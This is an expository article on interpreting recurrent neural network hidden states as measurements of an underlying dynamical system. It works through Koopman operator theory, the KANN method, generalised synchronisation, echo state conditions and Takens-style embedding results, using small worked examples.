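# Analysing recurrent neural network hidden states as samples of an underlying dynamical system

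## Hidden states, dynamical systems and measurements

A recurrent neural network processes sequences, such as the words of a review or the successive voltages in a recording of a heartbeat. It takes in one item at a time and carries forward a vector of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates at every step. In the standard design, early items can affect later outputs only through this vector. Hidden states are easy to record but hard to interpret, because a single step can yield hundreds of unlabelled numbers.

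One way to interpret a recurrent network's hidden states comes from the study of physical systems. Engineers who cannot observe an entire airflow place sensors in it and work from the readings. An analyst can likewise treat hidden states as readings from the unknown system that produces the network's inputs, and apply the mathematics that engineers use on sensor data. That mathematics centres on the Koopman operator, which describes how measurements of a system change from one step to the next.

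### The network

Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, write a recurrent network as

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t),  t = 1, 2, …

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state after that step, and F is the update function. Training sets the weights in F, and after that F is the same at every step. A further component, the readout, turns a hidden state into an output.

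In one experiment, Naiman and Azencot trained a network to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They represented each word as 128 numbers, used a hidden state of 256 numbers, and padded each review to 1,000 steps. A batch of 64 reviews therefore produces 64,000 hidden states, or about 16 million numbers.

Three forms of F are common. The vanilla RNN multiplies the previous hidden state and the current input by fixed matrices, adds the results, and applies a squashing function such as tanh to each entry. The LSTM (long short-term memory) adds a second vector, the cell state, and uses gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the cell state to keep, overwrite and pass on. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) also uses gates but has only one state vector. For an LSTM, the equation above holds only if h_t stands for both the hidden state and the cell state, because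 the next step depends on both. Recording the full state of an LSTM therefore requires saving both vectors.

Naiman and Azencot also include attention models, which include transformers, under the same equation. The equation fits these models less closely, because an attention layer computes from all the earlier positions instead of from a single previous vector of fixed size.

### Dynamical systems and eigenvalues

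A discrete-time dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule that gives the next state from the present one:

z_{t+1} = φ(z_t).

The underlying dynamical system is the source, the unknown process that produces the network's inputs. Its full condition at step t is the source state z_t, and the source map φ takes each state to the next. The source receives no outside input, so its present state determines its whole future. The network's map F, by contrast, needs a new input at every step.

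A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, φ(z*) = z*. For example, a ball at rest at the bottom of a bowl is at a fixed point. Holding a network's input constant makes F a dynamical system too, with its own fixed points. Much of the earlier work on trained recurrent networks, starting with Sussillo and Barak in 2013, studied how the network behaves near these points.

Linear systems, in which z_{t+1} = A z_t for some matrix A, are the easy case. An eigenvector of A is a direction v that A only rescales, so that A v = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. After n steps, the component along v is multiplied by λⁿ. With λ = 0.5 it halves at each step, with λ = 0.9 it loses a tenth, with λ = 1 it stays constant, and with λ above 1 it grows without limit. Eigenvalues can also be complex, λ = re^{iθ}. For a real matrix these come in pairs, and each pair describes a rotation through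 the angle θ at every step while the size changes by the factor r. A pair with r = 1 and θ equal to a twelfth of a full turn produces a cycle that repeats every twelve steps, like a seasonal pattern in monthly data.

The eigenvalues of a linear system determine how fast its modes decay and which of them oscillate. Most systems are nonlinear, but a linear approximation usually works well near a fixed point. The eigenvalues of that approximation describe the system's behaviour near the fixed point and may be misleading elsewhere.

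### The Koopman operator

We can avoid this problem by following measurements of the state instead of the state itself. An observable is a function g that assigns a number to each source state. For example, the temperature at one weather station is an observable of the atmosphere. The word comes from quantum mechanics, as Brunton, Budišić and colleagues (2021) note in *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems*, and is unrelated to "observability" in control theory. The proposal we examine is, roughly, that a network's hidden states are finite samples of such observables.

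The Koopman operator K turns an observable into another observable, the same measurement taken one step later:

(Kg)(z) = g(φ(z)), or Kg = g∘φ for short.

If g is today's temperature at the station, Kg is tomorrow's temperature there, regarded as a function of today's weather. K is linear whatever φ is. For two observables g₁ and g₂ and two numbers α and β,

K(αg₁ + βg₂)(z) = (αg₁ + βg₂)(φ(z))
= αg₁(φ(z)) + βg₂(φ(z)) = α(Kg₁)(z) + β(Kg₂)(z).

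The second line uses only the definition of function addition. The map φ stays inside the brackets throughout, so it can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

Even when a state consists of only two numbers, K acts on all functions of those numbers, which form an infinite-dimensional space. But the analyst can use eigenvalues again. An eigenfunction of K is an observable g, not zero everywhere, that satisfies Kg = λg. Its value is multiplied by λ at every step, whether the starting state is near a fixed point or far from one.

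### A worked example

Take a source with two coordinates, x and y, and let a prime mark the value one step later:

x′ = 0.9x
y′ = 0.5y + 0.31x²

(In this example x and y are just the coordinates of the source state, not inputs or outputs of a network.) Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, work through the general form, which they credit to Tu and colleagues' *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2013). The square makes the rule nonlinear. Now add x² to the list of things to measure. Its next value is (0.9x)² = 0.81x², so all three observables evolve together by a matrix:

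```
[  x′   ]   [ 0.9   0     0    ] [ x  ]
[  y′   ] = [ 0     0.5   0.31 ] [ y  ]
[ (x²)′ ]   [ 0     0     0.81 ] [ x² ]
```

This is exact. The set {x, y, x²} is closed, in the sense that each of its members one step later is a weighted sum of the members now. The eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. Those of 0.9 and 0.81 belong to x and x². The remaining one belongs to a combination that is not obvious from the equations, y − x²:

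y′ − (x²)′ = 0.5y + 0.31x² − 0.81x² = 0.5(y − x²).

From a start at x = 1 and y = 3, the first steps run as follows.

| Step | x | y | x² | y − x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.156 | 0.656 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.781 | 0.531 | 0.25 |

The column for y does not shrink at a single rate because each value is the sum of a part that halves at each step and a part that is multiplied by 0.81. It therefore drops quickly at first and then more slowly, as the system approaches the curve y = x². The last column changes by the same factor at every step.

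By contrast, the local method linearises the system around its only fixed point, the origin. This drops the x² term and leaves y′ = 0.5y. After ten steps from the same start, the approximation gives a y of about 0.003, while the true value is about 0.124, some forty times as large.

Three eigenvalues need not correspond to three separate processes, because the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, provided that the space of observables contains such products. Its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. In the example, the eigenvalue 0.81 is 0.9 squared and describes the same decay in x. Further products give an endless list of eigenfunctions, including x(y − x²), which is multiplied by 0.45 at each step.

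### Why practice is approximate

The example was chosen to work. A slightly different source, with the single coordinate x and the rule x′ = 0.9x − 0.1x², has no finite list of powers that is closed, because predicting the highest power in the list always requires higher ones. To predict x, the analyst needs x². To predict x², she needs x³ and x⁴, and to predict x⁴, she needs powers up to x⁸. Brunton and colleagues concluded in 2015 that finite closed sets that include the state itself are "quite rare".

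*Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria* (2023) disproves their further claim, which others repeated, that such a set can exist only for a system with a single isolated fixed point. It gives smooth systems with any finite number of isolated fixed points that do have such sets. The original argument was that a linear system has either one fixed point or a whole line or plane of them. But the nonlinear system need only occupy a curved surface inside the larger linear one, and that surface can cross a line of fixed points at several separate places. *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets* (2023) does prove a narrower limit: under specific further conditions, no continuous linear representation of a system with several isolated fixed points can be one-to-one, so some different states end up with the same description.

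In practice, the analyst picks a finite set of observables that is not closed and accepts an error, whose size depends heavily on the choice of set. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, measure this error for a close variant of the example above, x′ = 0.9x and y′ = 0.4(sin y + x²) + 0.01y², with x and y between −1 and 1. The set {1, x, x²} is closed and has no error, but it contains no information about y. Adding y brings the worst-case relative error, over all the functions that the set can express, to 4.8%. Also adding y² raises it to 82.3%, because the next value of y² depends on functions that the set lacks.

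Errors also build up over several steps. Mezić and colleagues point out that when a set of measurements is not closed, repeated prediction can break the relations among them. For example, the predicted value of x² can drift away from the square of the predicted x.

The fit also depends on which states the data cover. In the first example, suppose the analyst records only x and y, without x², and only after the system has settled onto the curve y = x². On that curve, y is multiplied by exactly 0.81 at each step. A linear fit to these data is perfect and returns the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.81, but it does not recover the rate of 0.5 and fails when the system is moved off the curve. *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* reports the same pattern for the standard estimation method. In some systems, the method's eigenvalues closely match those of the Koopman operator near an attractor, a set of states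 towards which the system settles, but not far from it. Hidden states recorded from a network on its usual inputs may well also cover only states near an attractor.

### From Koopman to recurrent networks

Koopman introduced the operator in *Hamiltonian Systems and Transformations in Hilbert Space* (1931) for Hamiltonian systems, which are idealised mechanical systems without friction. In the past two decades, Mezić and collaborators extended the theory to systems that lose energy. In fluid mechanics, Schmid's *Dynamic mode decomposition of numerical and experimental data* (2010) introduced a practical method for extracting patterns of motion directly from recorded or simulated flows. Rowley and colleagues had already connected this method to Koopman's operator, which gave engineers a reason to trust a linear method on nonlinear flows. Naiman and Azencot applied these tools to trained sequence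 networks in a 2021 preprint and called their method Koopman Analysis of Neural Networks, or KANN. They believed that they were the first to use a Koopman-based method to understand trained networks, though several groups had already used the theory to study how networks train. The peer-reviewed version is *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks* (Naiman and Azencot, 2023), published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

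What they hoped to get out of it was an account of what a network remembers and for how long. KANN fits a single matrix that carries each hidden state to the next. An eigenvector of that matrix picks out a pattern in the hidden state, and its eigenvalue gives the rate at which the pattern fades. Naiman and Azencot turn the rate into a number of steps, the memory horizon:

τ(ε) = log ε / log|λ|,

where ε is a small threshold below which the analyst regards the pattern as gone. With ε = 0.01, a pattern with |λ| = 0.5 is gone after 7 steps and one with |λ| = 0.9 after 44. The formula becomes touchy close to 1, which is where long memories are. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives 458 steps and one of 0.999 gives about 4,600, so on a review of 1,000 words an error of 0.009 in the estimate can decide whether the analyst thinks that the opening sentence still counts at the end.

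## Stating the assumption and checking that it can hold

A matrix fitted to hidden states describes the source only if the hidden states measure it. Naiman and Azencot argue for this in four steps, all in one paragraph.

1. The inputs follow a fixed rule, x_{t+1} = φ(x_t). The rule is unknown and may be complicated.
2. φ is a different map from the network's update function F, because it acts on inputs alone.
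3. The hidden states are finite samples of observations of this system. At each step t there is a true observable f_t, and h_t lists approximate values of f_t at k points, where k is the number of hidden units.
4. The hidden states therefore have an approximate Koopman representation, and a matrix of moderate size can approximate how they change.

Step 4 does not follow from steps 1 to 3. The Koopman operator turns an observable g into g∘φ, so we must also assume that f_{t+1} = f_t∘φ. Any list of k numbers is a sample of some function, so calling h_t a sample of f_t does not determine how f_t leads to f_{t+1}.

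Step 1 also assumes more than it needs to, because it treats each input as the full state of the source. This fails for a heartbeat recording, where the voltage passes through the same value on the way up and on the way down, so one reading does not determine the next. The usual fix is to treat the input, too, as a measurement of the source state z_t, writing x_t = ω(z_t), where ω is a fixed function called the observation map. Then only the source state has to follow the fixed rule.

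### One function at many states, or many functions at one state

Taken literally, step 3 says that

h_t = (f_t(z₁), f_t(z₂), …, f_t(z_k)).

The k source states z_i stay fixed while the function f_t changes at each step. If f_{t+1} = f_t∘φ holds, unit i has the value f₀(φᵗ(z_i)) at step t, so each unit follows its own copy of the source from its own starting state z_i. The film-review network would need 256 such copies, one for each unit, even though all the units receive the same review as input.

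The alternative is

h_t = (g₁(z_t), g₂(z_t), …, g_k(z_t)).

Here the functions stay fixed and the source state changes, as with 256 instruments at one weather station. Naiman and Azencot seem to have this in mind elsewhere when they list hidden states alongside velocity, sea level and temperature as examples of observations.

Their regression needs the second formula, with k fixed observables and one moving state. It stacks the hidden states of a batch of reviews at step t as the rows of a matrix H_t and looks for the one matrix C that minimises

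Σ_t |H_t C − H_{t+1}|².

Each column of C holds the weights that predict one unit's next value from the present values of all the units. (KANN first changes the basis of the hidden states, which makes no difference here.) The weights are the same for every review and every step, so each unit has to measure the same quantity throughout. This condition holds if h_t = g(z_t) for a fixed list of functions g, and every pair of successive rows then has the form g(z), g(φ(z)).

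Gulina and Mauroy (2020), in *Two methods to approximate the Koopman operator with a reservoir computer*, set up the same least-squares problem on purpose. A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with random internal weights, in which training adjusts only the readout. They fed one a trajectory of a known system, used its hidden states and the inputs as observables, and fitted one matrix to pairs of successive observable values.

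Applying the same formula to the literal version of step 3 would make C express the value of f_t at φ(z_j) as a weighted sum of f_t's values at z₁, …, z_k. Every review would then have to supply a different function sampled at the same 256 source states, but nothing in a recurrent network determines what those states are.

### The cosine example

Naiman and Azencot illustrate step 3 by sampling f_t(z) = cos(tz) at points z₁, …, z_k, which turns a smooth function into a list of k numbers. The example does not follow Koopman dynamics, because no fixed rule φ on the coordinate z gives f_{t+1} = f_t∘φ.

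To get from f₁ = cos z to f₂ = cos 2z, the rule must satisfy cos φ(z) = cos 2z, and φ(z) = 2z does. The same rule then turns f₂ into cos(2·2z) = cos 4z, whereas the example requires f₃ = cos 3z. At z = 60° the two values are −0.5 and −1. Choosing another φ does not help. Since cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1, any φ that gets the first step right gives

f₂(φ(z)) = 2cos²φ(z) − 1 = 2cos²(2z) − 1 = cos 4z.

One repair is to double the frequency at each step instead of raising it by one. With f_t(z) = cos(2ᵗz) and the doubling map φ(z) = 2z,

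f_t(φ(z)) = cos(2ᵗ·2z) = cos(2ᵗ⁺¹z) = f_{t+1}(z),

and this holds at every step.

We can also keep the original functions by giving the source a second coordinate. Let the source state be (z, θ), let the rule be φ(z, θ) = (z, θ + z), and let the measurement be cos θ. If θ starts at 0, the measurement after t steps is cos(tz). Now z is a constant speed and θ is the angle turned so far. The original version failed because z alone does not record how far the angle has turned. Text will need a similarly enlarged source state.

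### From the input history to the source state

There is a more serious gap. The regression needs h_t to be a fixed function of the present source state z_t, but a recurrent network computes h_t from everything it has read:

h_t = F(F(F(…, x_{t−2}), x_{t−1}), x_t).

Hart (2021) stresses in *Reservoir Computing with Dynamical Systems* that the hidden state depends on all past observations. The same source state could correspond to different hidden states if the input histories or the network's starting states differ.

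Two conditions close the gap. One is that the source is invertible, so that z_t determines z_{t−1} = φ⁻¹(z_t), and with it z_{t−2} and the whole past. The input history is then a function of z_t. The other is the echo state property: for each input history reaching back indefinitely, exactly one history of hidden states satisfies the update equation. Under both conditions, z_t determines the input history and the input history determines h_t. So there is a map f with

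h_t = f(z_t).

This relation is called generalised synchronisation, a term from the study of chaotic systems in which one system drives another. The k coordinates of f are the k fixed observables that the regression requires.

Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega (2020), in *Chaos on compact manifolds*, proved that such a map exists under conditions that an analyst can at least partly check. Their Theorem III.1 assumes three things:

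- φ is continuous and invertible with a continuous inverse, on a compact space of source states (for a set in ordinary space, this means closed and bounded);
- the observation map ω is continuous;
- F is continuous and contracts in the hidden state. That is, there is a number c below 1 such that, for any two hidden states h and h′ in some closed region that F never leaves, and any input x from the source, the distance between F(h, x) and F(h′, x) is at most c times the distance between h and h′.

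The theorem then gives the echo state property within that region and a continuous f. This f is the only map into the region that satisfies

f(z) = F(f(φ⁻¹(z)), ω(z)) for every source state z.

The equation is the network's update rule rewritten as a condition on f. The proof starts from any continuous guess for f, such as a constant, and puts it into the right-hand side to get a new guess. Because F contracts, each round multiplies the gap between any two guesses by at most c, so all guesses converge to the same f. With c = 0.5, ten rounds shrink the gap at least a thousandfold.

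A vanilla RNN with a tanh activation satisfies the contraction condition if the matrix that multiplies the previous hidden state has a largest singular value below 1. This value is the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and an analyst who has the weights can compute it directly.

Invertibility also matters, as the doubling map shows. This map doubles an angle, and it is not invertible because 0° and 180° both lead to 0°. Take a network with one hidden unit and the rule h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + cos θ_t, and suppose the present angle is 0°. If the angle was always 0°, h_t is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If the preceding angles, going backwards, were 180°, 90°, 45° and so on, h_t is about 0.71. Both histories obey the doubling rule and end at the same source state, so h_t is not a function of that state. Sources governed by ordinary differential equations, such as most models in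 mechanics, usually avoid this problem because the equations can be run backwards.

For f to be differentiable as well as continuous, the theorem needs more. The source states must form a smooth compact space, φ, its inverse and ω must be continuously differentiable, F must be twice continuously differentiable, and the closed region must be convex. There is also a condition on speed:

L < min{1, 1/S}.

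L is the largest factor by which F can stretch a small difference in the hidden state, and S is the same for φ⁻¹ and the source state. In effect, differences in the hidden state must shrink faster than the source shrinks distances between nearby states. Suppose the source shrinks some distances to 0.3 of their length at each step. Going backwards, those distances grow by a factor of about 3.3 per step, so a tiny change in the present source state corresponds to larger and larger changes further back. A network that only halves old differences at each step may not damp these changes fast enough. The theorem requires L below 0.3 for this source.

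Step 4 does not depend on differentiability, because the Koopman operator can act on functions that are only continuous. Differentiability matters more for whether the hidden states preserve the geometry of the source. Neither part of the theorem guarantees that f is one-to-one, so two source states may still share a hidden state.

### A one-unit network driven by a rotation

The same one-unit network can be solved completely for an invertible source. Let the source state be an angle θ that advances by π/2, a quarter turn, at each step, and let the input be cos θ:

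h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + cos θ_t.

The source is compact and invertible, and the network contracts with c = 0.5. By the theorem, there is a unique f with f(θ) = 0.5f(θ − π/2) + cos θ. Try f(θ) = a cos θ + b sin θ. Since cos(θ − π/2) = sin θ and sin(θ − π/2) = −cos θ,

a cos θ + b sin θ = 0.5(a sin θ − b cos θ) + cos θ.

Matching the cosine terms gives a = 1 − 0.5b, and matching the sine terms gives b = 0.5a. So a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, and

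h = 0.8 cos θ + 0.4 sin θ.

The table starts the network at 0 and at 10, with the source at θ = 0 in both cases.

| Step | θ | h from 0 | h from 10 | 0.8 cos θ + 0.4 sin θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 1 | π/2 | 0 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | π | −1 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 3π/2 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.797 | 0.836 | 0.8 |

The hidden state's distance from the value given by the formula halves at every step, whatever the starting state. After a start-up period, often called the washout, the hidden state is effectively a measurement of θ. When Grigoryeva and her coauthors drove a three-unit system with one coordinate of the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system, they treated the first half of a 4,000-step run as washout.

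Noise in the inputs has a limited effect on the hidden state. In *Generalised Synchronisations, Embeddings, and Approximations for Continuous Time Reservoir Computers*, Hart (2022) shows that, in continuous-time networks, synchronisation survives white noise in the observations, apart from a random disturbance that keeps decaying back towards zero. In the one-unit example, independent noise with standard deviation s on each input gives the hidden state an error with standard deviation of about 1.15s, because the network halves its old errors at every step.

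Synchronisation makes the hidden units observables of the source, but not necessarily a good set of observables. Even when h_t = f(z_t) holds exactly, step 4 gives only an approximation, and with one unit the approximation is useless. As θ goes round, the settled hidden state cycles through 0.8, 0.4, −0.8 and −0.4. The products of successive values are 0.32, −0.32, 0.32 and −0.32, which add up to zero, so the best single multiplier for predicting the next value from the present one is 0. This unit alone is not a closed set in the sense of the earlier worked example. Adding a second unit that copies cos θ closes the set, because the two units together determine cos θ and sin θ, and a rotation turns each of these into a weighted sum of the two.

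### Text

Film reviews do not satisfy step 1 as written. Each word always has the same input vector, so x_{t+1} = φ(x_t) would allow each word only one successor. Once a review used "the" a second time, it would repeat the same sequence of words forever.

The contradiction disappears if the source state is richer: an entire text, extending indefinitely in both directions, with a pointer at the current word. The rule φ moves the pointer one word to the right, and ω returns the word under it. *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) uses sequence spaces of this kind, on which the shift is continuous and has a continuous inverse. If the vocabulary is finite, the space of all such texts is also compact. Theorem III.1 therefore covers any text, provided that F contracts.

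This makes the assumption trivial, since every sequence then satisfies it, even a series of coin flips. Koopman analysis may also reveal no structure. For independent coin flips, the only eigenfunctions of the shift with finite variance are constants. A non-constant eigenfunction would stay correlated with its own past forever, which is impossible here because flips that are far apart are uncorrelated.

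The other option is to let the source be random and settle for averages. The stochastic Koopman operator takes an observable to its expected value one step later:

(Kg)(z) = E[g(z_{t+1}) | z_t = z].

Suppose "bad" follows "not" 60% of the time and "good" follows it 40% of the time, and g scores "good" as 1 and "bad" as −1. Then Kg at "not" is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, although neither word has that score. *Beyond expectations* (2023) explains that applying the operator n times gives the expected value after n steps. Because the operator gives only the expected value, two sources with the same average score give the same result, even if scores barely vary in one and vary widely in the other.

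The regression can stay as it is, because least squares already estimates the average next hidden state, within the limits of a linear formula. The claim is now that C approximates the average behaviour of the hidden states, rather than a rule that holds for every review.

The stochastic version also requires that applying the one-step operator twice gives the two-step operator. *Robust Approximation of the Stochastic Koopman Operator* (2020) states this requirement for systems whose randomness comes from independent, identically distributed draws. Words are not independent draws, and the current word alone does not determine the probabilities for the next one. For example, different words tend to follow "why not" and "was not". The source state must therefore include enough of the preceding words to determine those probabilities, and nobody knows how many that takes for ordinary prose.

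For driven systems, Brunton and colleagues describe an operator that includes the driving system's state, then average it over the driving system to get an operator on functions of the driven state alone. Applied to a recurrent network, this gives the expected next value of any function of the hidden state. Take h_t = 0.5h_{t−1} + x_t again, but let a fair coin set x_t to 1 or −1. The expected next value of h is 0.5h, so the hidden state is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5, which is the network's weight on h_{t−1} and does not depend on the coin.

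Padding creates a different problem for the assumption. Naiman and Azencot report in the preprint that fewer than 2% of the reviews have at least 800 words. Zeros fill the rest of the 1,000 steps, so nearly every sequence contains a stretch of constant input. If the zeros follow the review, all reviews end in the same input, and the source is not invertible unless its state also records the words. If the zeros come first, the same input is followed by many different opening words. A simple precaution is to leave the padded steps out of the regression.

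### Networks with long memories

Contraction is the hardest premise to reconcile with a network that performs well. To classify a whole review, a network has to retain information from the opening, but a contracting network loses information about its past at a fixed minimum rate. Naiman and Azencot's fit to the film-review network gave dominant eigenvalues of 0.9999, 0.9965 and the pair 0.9942 ± 0.0035i. These describe C, which need not match the contraction of F. But if 0.9999 did reflect the network's rate of forgetting, about 90% of a difference in that direction would remain after 1,000 steps. The echo state property could then hold in theory but have little effect over the length of a review.

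In the extreme case the property fails altogether. Replace the weight 0.5 in the rotation example by 1, so that the network adds up its inputs:

h_t = h_{t−1} + cos θ_t.

The hidden state is then 0.5 cos θ + 0.5 sin θ plus a constant that depends on where the network and the source started, so the effect of those starting points never fades. This is a concern because a sensible way of classifying reviews, keeping a running count of favourable words minus unfavourable ones, works in much the same way. Naiman and Azencot report earlier work by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, which found that networks trained on this task mainly count in this way, with hidden states drawn towards a line along which the count moves.

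A network that fails the contraction test may still synchronise, because contraction is sufficient for synchronisation but not necessary. Grigoryeva and colleagues give the delay line as an example. A two-cell delay line stores the present input and the previous one, so a new input x changes the state from (a, b) to (x, a). Given the same inputs, two states that differ only in a are just as far apart after one step, so the map does not contract, but they are identical after two.

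The echo state property is the weaker requirement, and for an invertible source it is enough. For networks in continuous time, Hart proves that a slightly stronger, uniform form of generalised synchronisation exists if and only if trajectories from any two starting states in the region approach each other at a rate that does not depend on the source state. Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the Past*, reach a similar conclusion for discrete time, where the echo state property alone makes the proof's successive guesses converge if the set of possible state histories is compact. The hidden states of a GRU that starts from zero stay between −1 and 1, so compactness is a reasonable assumption in that case.

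But a system can forget its starting state without having the echo state property. Ortega and Rossmannek give a counterexample in which the state is a number between 0 and 1, the rule squares it at each step and ignores the input, and 0 and 1 count as the same point. Every starting state ends up at that point, so the system forgets where it began. But any state h could have come from √h, and that from its own square root, so infinitely many hidden-state histories fit the same inputs. The property fails because states just below 1 can take arbitrarily long to move away from 1.

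A network may also have several synchronisations at once, each in its own region of hidden-state space. Hart drove a two-unit system with one coordinate of a circular motion, and from four different starting points it settled onto four separate copies of the circle. The relation h_t = f(z_t) still holds within each region, but f differs between regions, so a regression that pools all four mixes four sets of observables.

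An analyst who trains the network herself can constrain it to be stable from the start. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) adds sufficient conditions for stability in LSTMs to those already known for vanilla RNNs, and finds that stable models often perform about as well as unstable ones. Revay and Manchester (2019), however, thought that the methods then available for imposing stability made models considerably less expressive (*Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*).

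An analyst can check this directly on a network trained by someone else by running it twice on the same inputs from different starting states and measuring the distance between the hidden states of the two runs. If the distance shrinks quickly on many input sequences, the analyst can discard the washout (the early states that still depend on the starting state) and treat the remaining hidden states as measurements of the source. Gulina and Mauroy recommend discarding the first states for this reason, whereas Naiman and Azencot start their sum at the first step.

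When the distance shrinks slowly, discarding early steps does not help, because the washout takes more steps than the data contains. At a rate of 0.9999 per step, the starting difference takes about 46,000 steps to shrink by 99%. If the source is invertible and every sequence starts from the same hidden state, the weaker relation h_t = f_t(z_t) still holds, but the observables change from step to step. A single matrix C fitted across all the steps then has to average over these changing observables.

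## Checking that hidden states carry the state of the source

Under generalised synchronisation, h_t = f(z_t), each hidden unit is a measurement of the source, but f may map several source states to the same hidden state. In the extreme case, a network whose weights are all zero synchronises with any source because f is constant, and its hidden states contain no information about the source.

The one-unit network driven by a rotation has a milder form of the problem. Once settled, its hidden state is h = 0.8 cos θ + 0.4 sin θ, which equals 0.8 at both θ = 0° and θ ≈ 53°. A quarter turn later, the hidden state is 0.4 if it started at 0° and −0.4 if it started at 53°. No formula, linear or nonlinear, can determine from h = 0.8 alone which value will follow.

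If f is one-to-one, the problem goes away, because the hidden state determines the source state, f⁻¹(h_t), and with it the next hidden state, f(φ(f⁻¹(h_t))). Mathematicians usually make the slightly stronger requirement that f be an embedding, a smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse on its image. Without a smooth inverse, a tiny error in the hidden state could correspond to a large error in the source state.

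### Takens' theorem and the delay line

The classic embedding result is Takens' theorem of 1981, which concerns one measurement repeated over time. Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega (2021), in *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems*, state it for a source whose states form a smooth compact space of dimension q, with φ and its inverse twice differentiable. Two conditions concern periodic points, the states to which the source returns after some number of steps:

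- there are only finitely many periodic points with period 2q or less;
- at any periodic point with period k below 2q, the derivative of φᵏ has distinct eigenvalues.

Then, for a generic twice-differentiable measurement ω, the map

z ↦ (ω(z), ω(φ(z)), …, ω(φ^{2q}(z)))

is an embedding. So 2q + 1 successive values of a single number determine the whole state of the source. For a three-dimensional source, that means seven values.

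The number 2q + 1 comes from counting dimensions. A closed curve (q = 1) drawn on a plane may cross itself like a figure of eight, and a small nudge moves the crossing without removing it. In three-dimensional space, a small nudge can lift one strand off the other. A small nudge can likewise remove the self-crossings of a q-dimensional surface if the surrounding space has at least 2q + 1 dimensions. Fewer values are sometimes enough. For the quarter-turn rotation, cos θ and the previous value, cos(θ − π/2) = sin θ, determine the angle.

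"Generic" means that an arbitrarily small change turns any measurement that fails into one that works, while a measurement that works survives small changes. Failures still happen, often because of a symmetry. The Lorenz equations, for example, are

dx/dt = 10(y − x),  dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y,  dz/dt = xy − 8z/3.

Reversing the signs of both x and y turns one solution into another with the same z. An analyst who measures only z therefore cannot tell which of the two mirror-image states the system is in, however many delayed values they use.

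The delay line is itself a simple recurrent network. With three cells its update rule is h_t = A h_{t−1} + C x_t, where

```
      [ 0  0  0 ]          [ 1 ]
A  =  [ 1  0  0 ]     C =  [ 0 ]
      [ 0  1  0 ]          [ 0 ]
```

This gives h_t = (x_t, x_{t−1}, x_{t−2}). Takens' theorem is therefore already a theorem about a recurrent network, one with 2q + 1 units and very particular weights. (The delay line looks backwards in time and the theorem forwards, which makes no difference for an invertible source.)

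### Theorems for other recurrent networks

Grigoryeva and colleagues extend the result to linear networks with random weights. In such a network, the synchronisation map is

f(z) = C ω(z) + A C ω(φ⁻¹(z)) + A² C ω(φ⁻²(z)) + …

so each unit holds its own weighted sum of all past measurements. Draw the entries of A and C from independent continuous distributions and scale them down enough for old inputs to fade. Then f is almost surely an embedding for a generic measurement, provided that the source meets these conditions:

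- as in Takens' theorem, it lives on a smooth compact space of dimension q, with φ and its inverse twice differentiable;
- it has finitely many periodic orbits in total, and at each of them, with period n, the derivative of φ⁻ⁿ has q distinct eigenvalues;
- the number of units N exceeds both 2q and the lowest common multiple of all the periods.

For a particular network, the main check is whether the vectors C, AC, …, A^{N−1}C are linearly independent. If A halves every unit, for example, all the units hold the same weighted sum of past inputs, multiplied by different constants, so a hundred units carry no more information about the inputs than one. If A has a full set of eigenvectors, the condition holds exactly when its eigenvalues are all different and C has a component along each eigenvector.

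The requirement of finitely many periodic orbits is stricter than Grigoryeva and colleagues suggest. They describe it as generic and cite the Kupka–Smale theorem, but that theorem gives finitely many orbits of each period, not finitely many in total. For example, the chaotic map that takes (x, y) to the fractional parts of (2x + y, x + y) has infinitely many periodic orbits, because every point with rational coordinates is periodic. Every map close enough to it also has infinitely many. Takens' original theorem covers this source, but the extension does not. Continuous-time systems mostly avoid the problem, because for almost any sampling interval the only periodic points of the sampled system are fixed points.

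As an illustration, Grigoryeva and colleagues fed the first coordinate of the Lorenz system into a random linear network with seven units. They plotted the hidden states along the three directions of greatest variation, and the plot closely resembled the original attractor. This evidence is visual, but the resemblance is striking for such a small random network given a single coordinate.

Trained networks differ from these in two ways. First, they are usually nonlinear. Grigoryeva and colleagues cite earlier embedding proofs for echo state networks, which are random networks with a squashing function, but those proofs have their own hypotheses. Second, and more importantly, "almost surely" refers to random weights, and training may well produce weights that merge source states if merging them helps with the task. For example, a film-review classifier doesn't need to distinguish between two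 reviews with the same balance of praise and blame.

Ng and Kutz (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings*, posted in May 2026, study the linear network h_{k+1} = W h_k + y_k + b, in which the input y_k has as many entries as the hidden state. They stack several successive hidden states into one long vector and assume that the corresponding stack of inputs already embeds the source. Their sufficient condition for the stacked hidden states to preserve this embedding is

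σ_max(W) < ½(1 + σ_min(W)²),

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest factors by which W stretches a vector. A matrix that shrinks every direction to 0.9 of its length passes, since the right-hand side is 0.905. A matrix with stretches of 0.9 and 0.1 fails, since the right-hand side is then 0.505.

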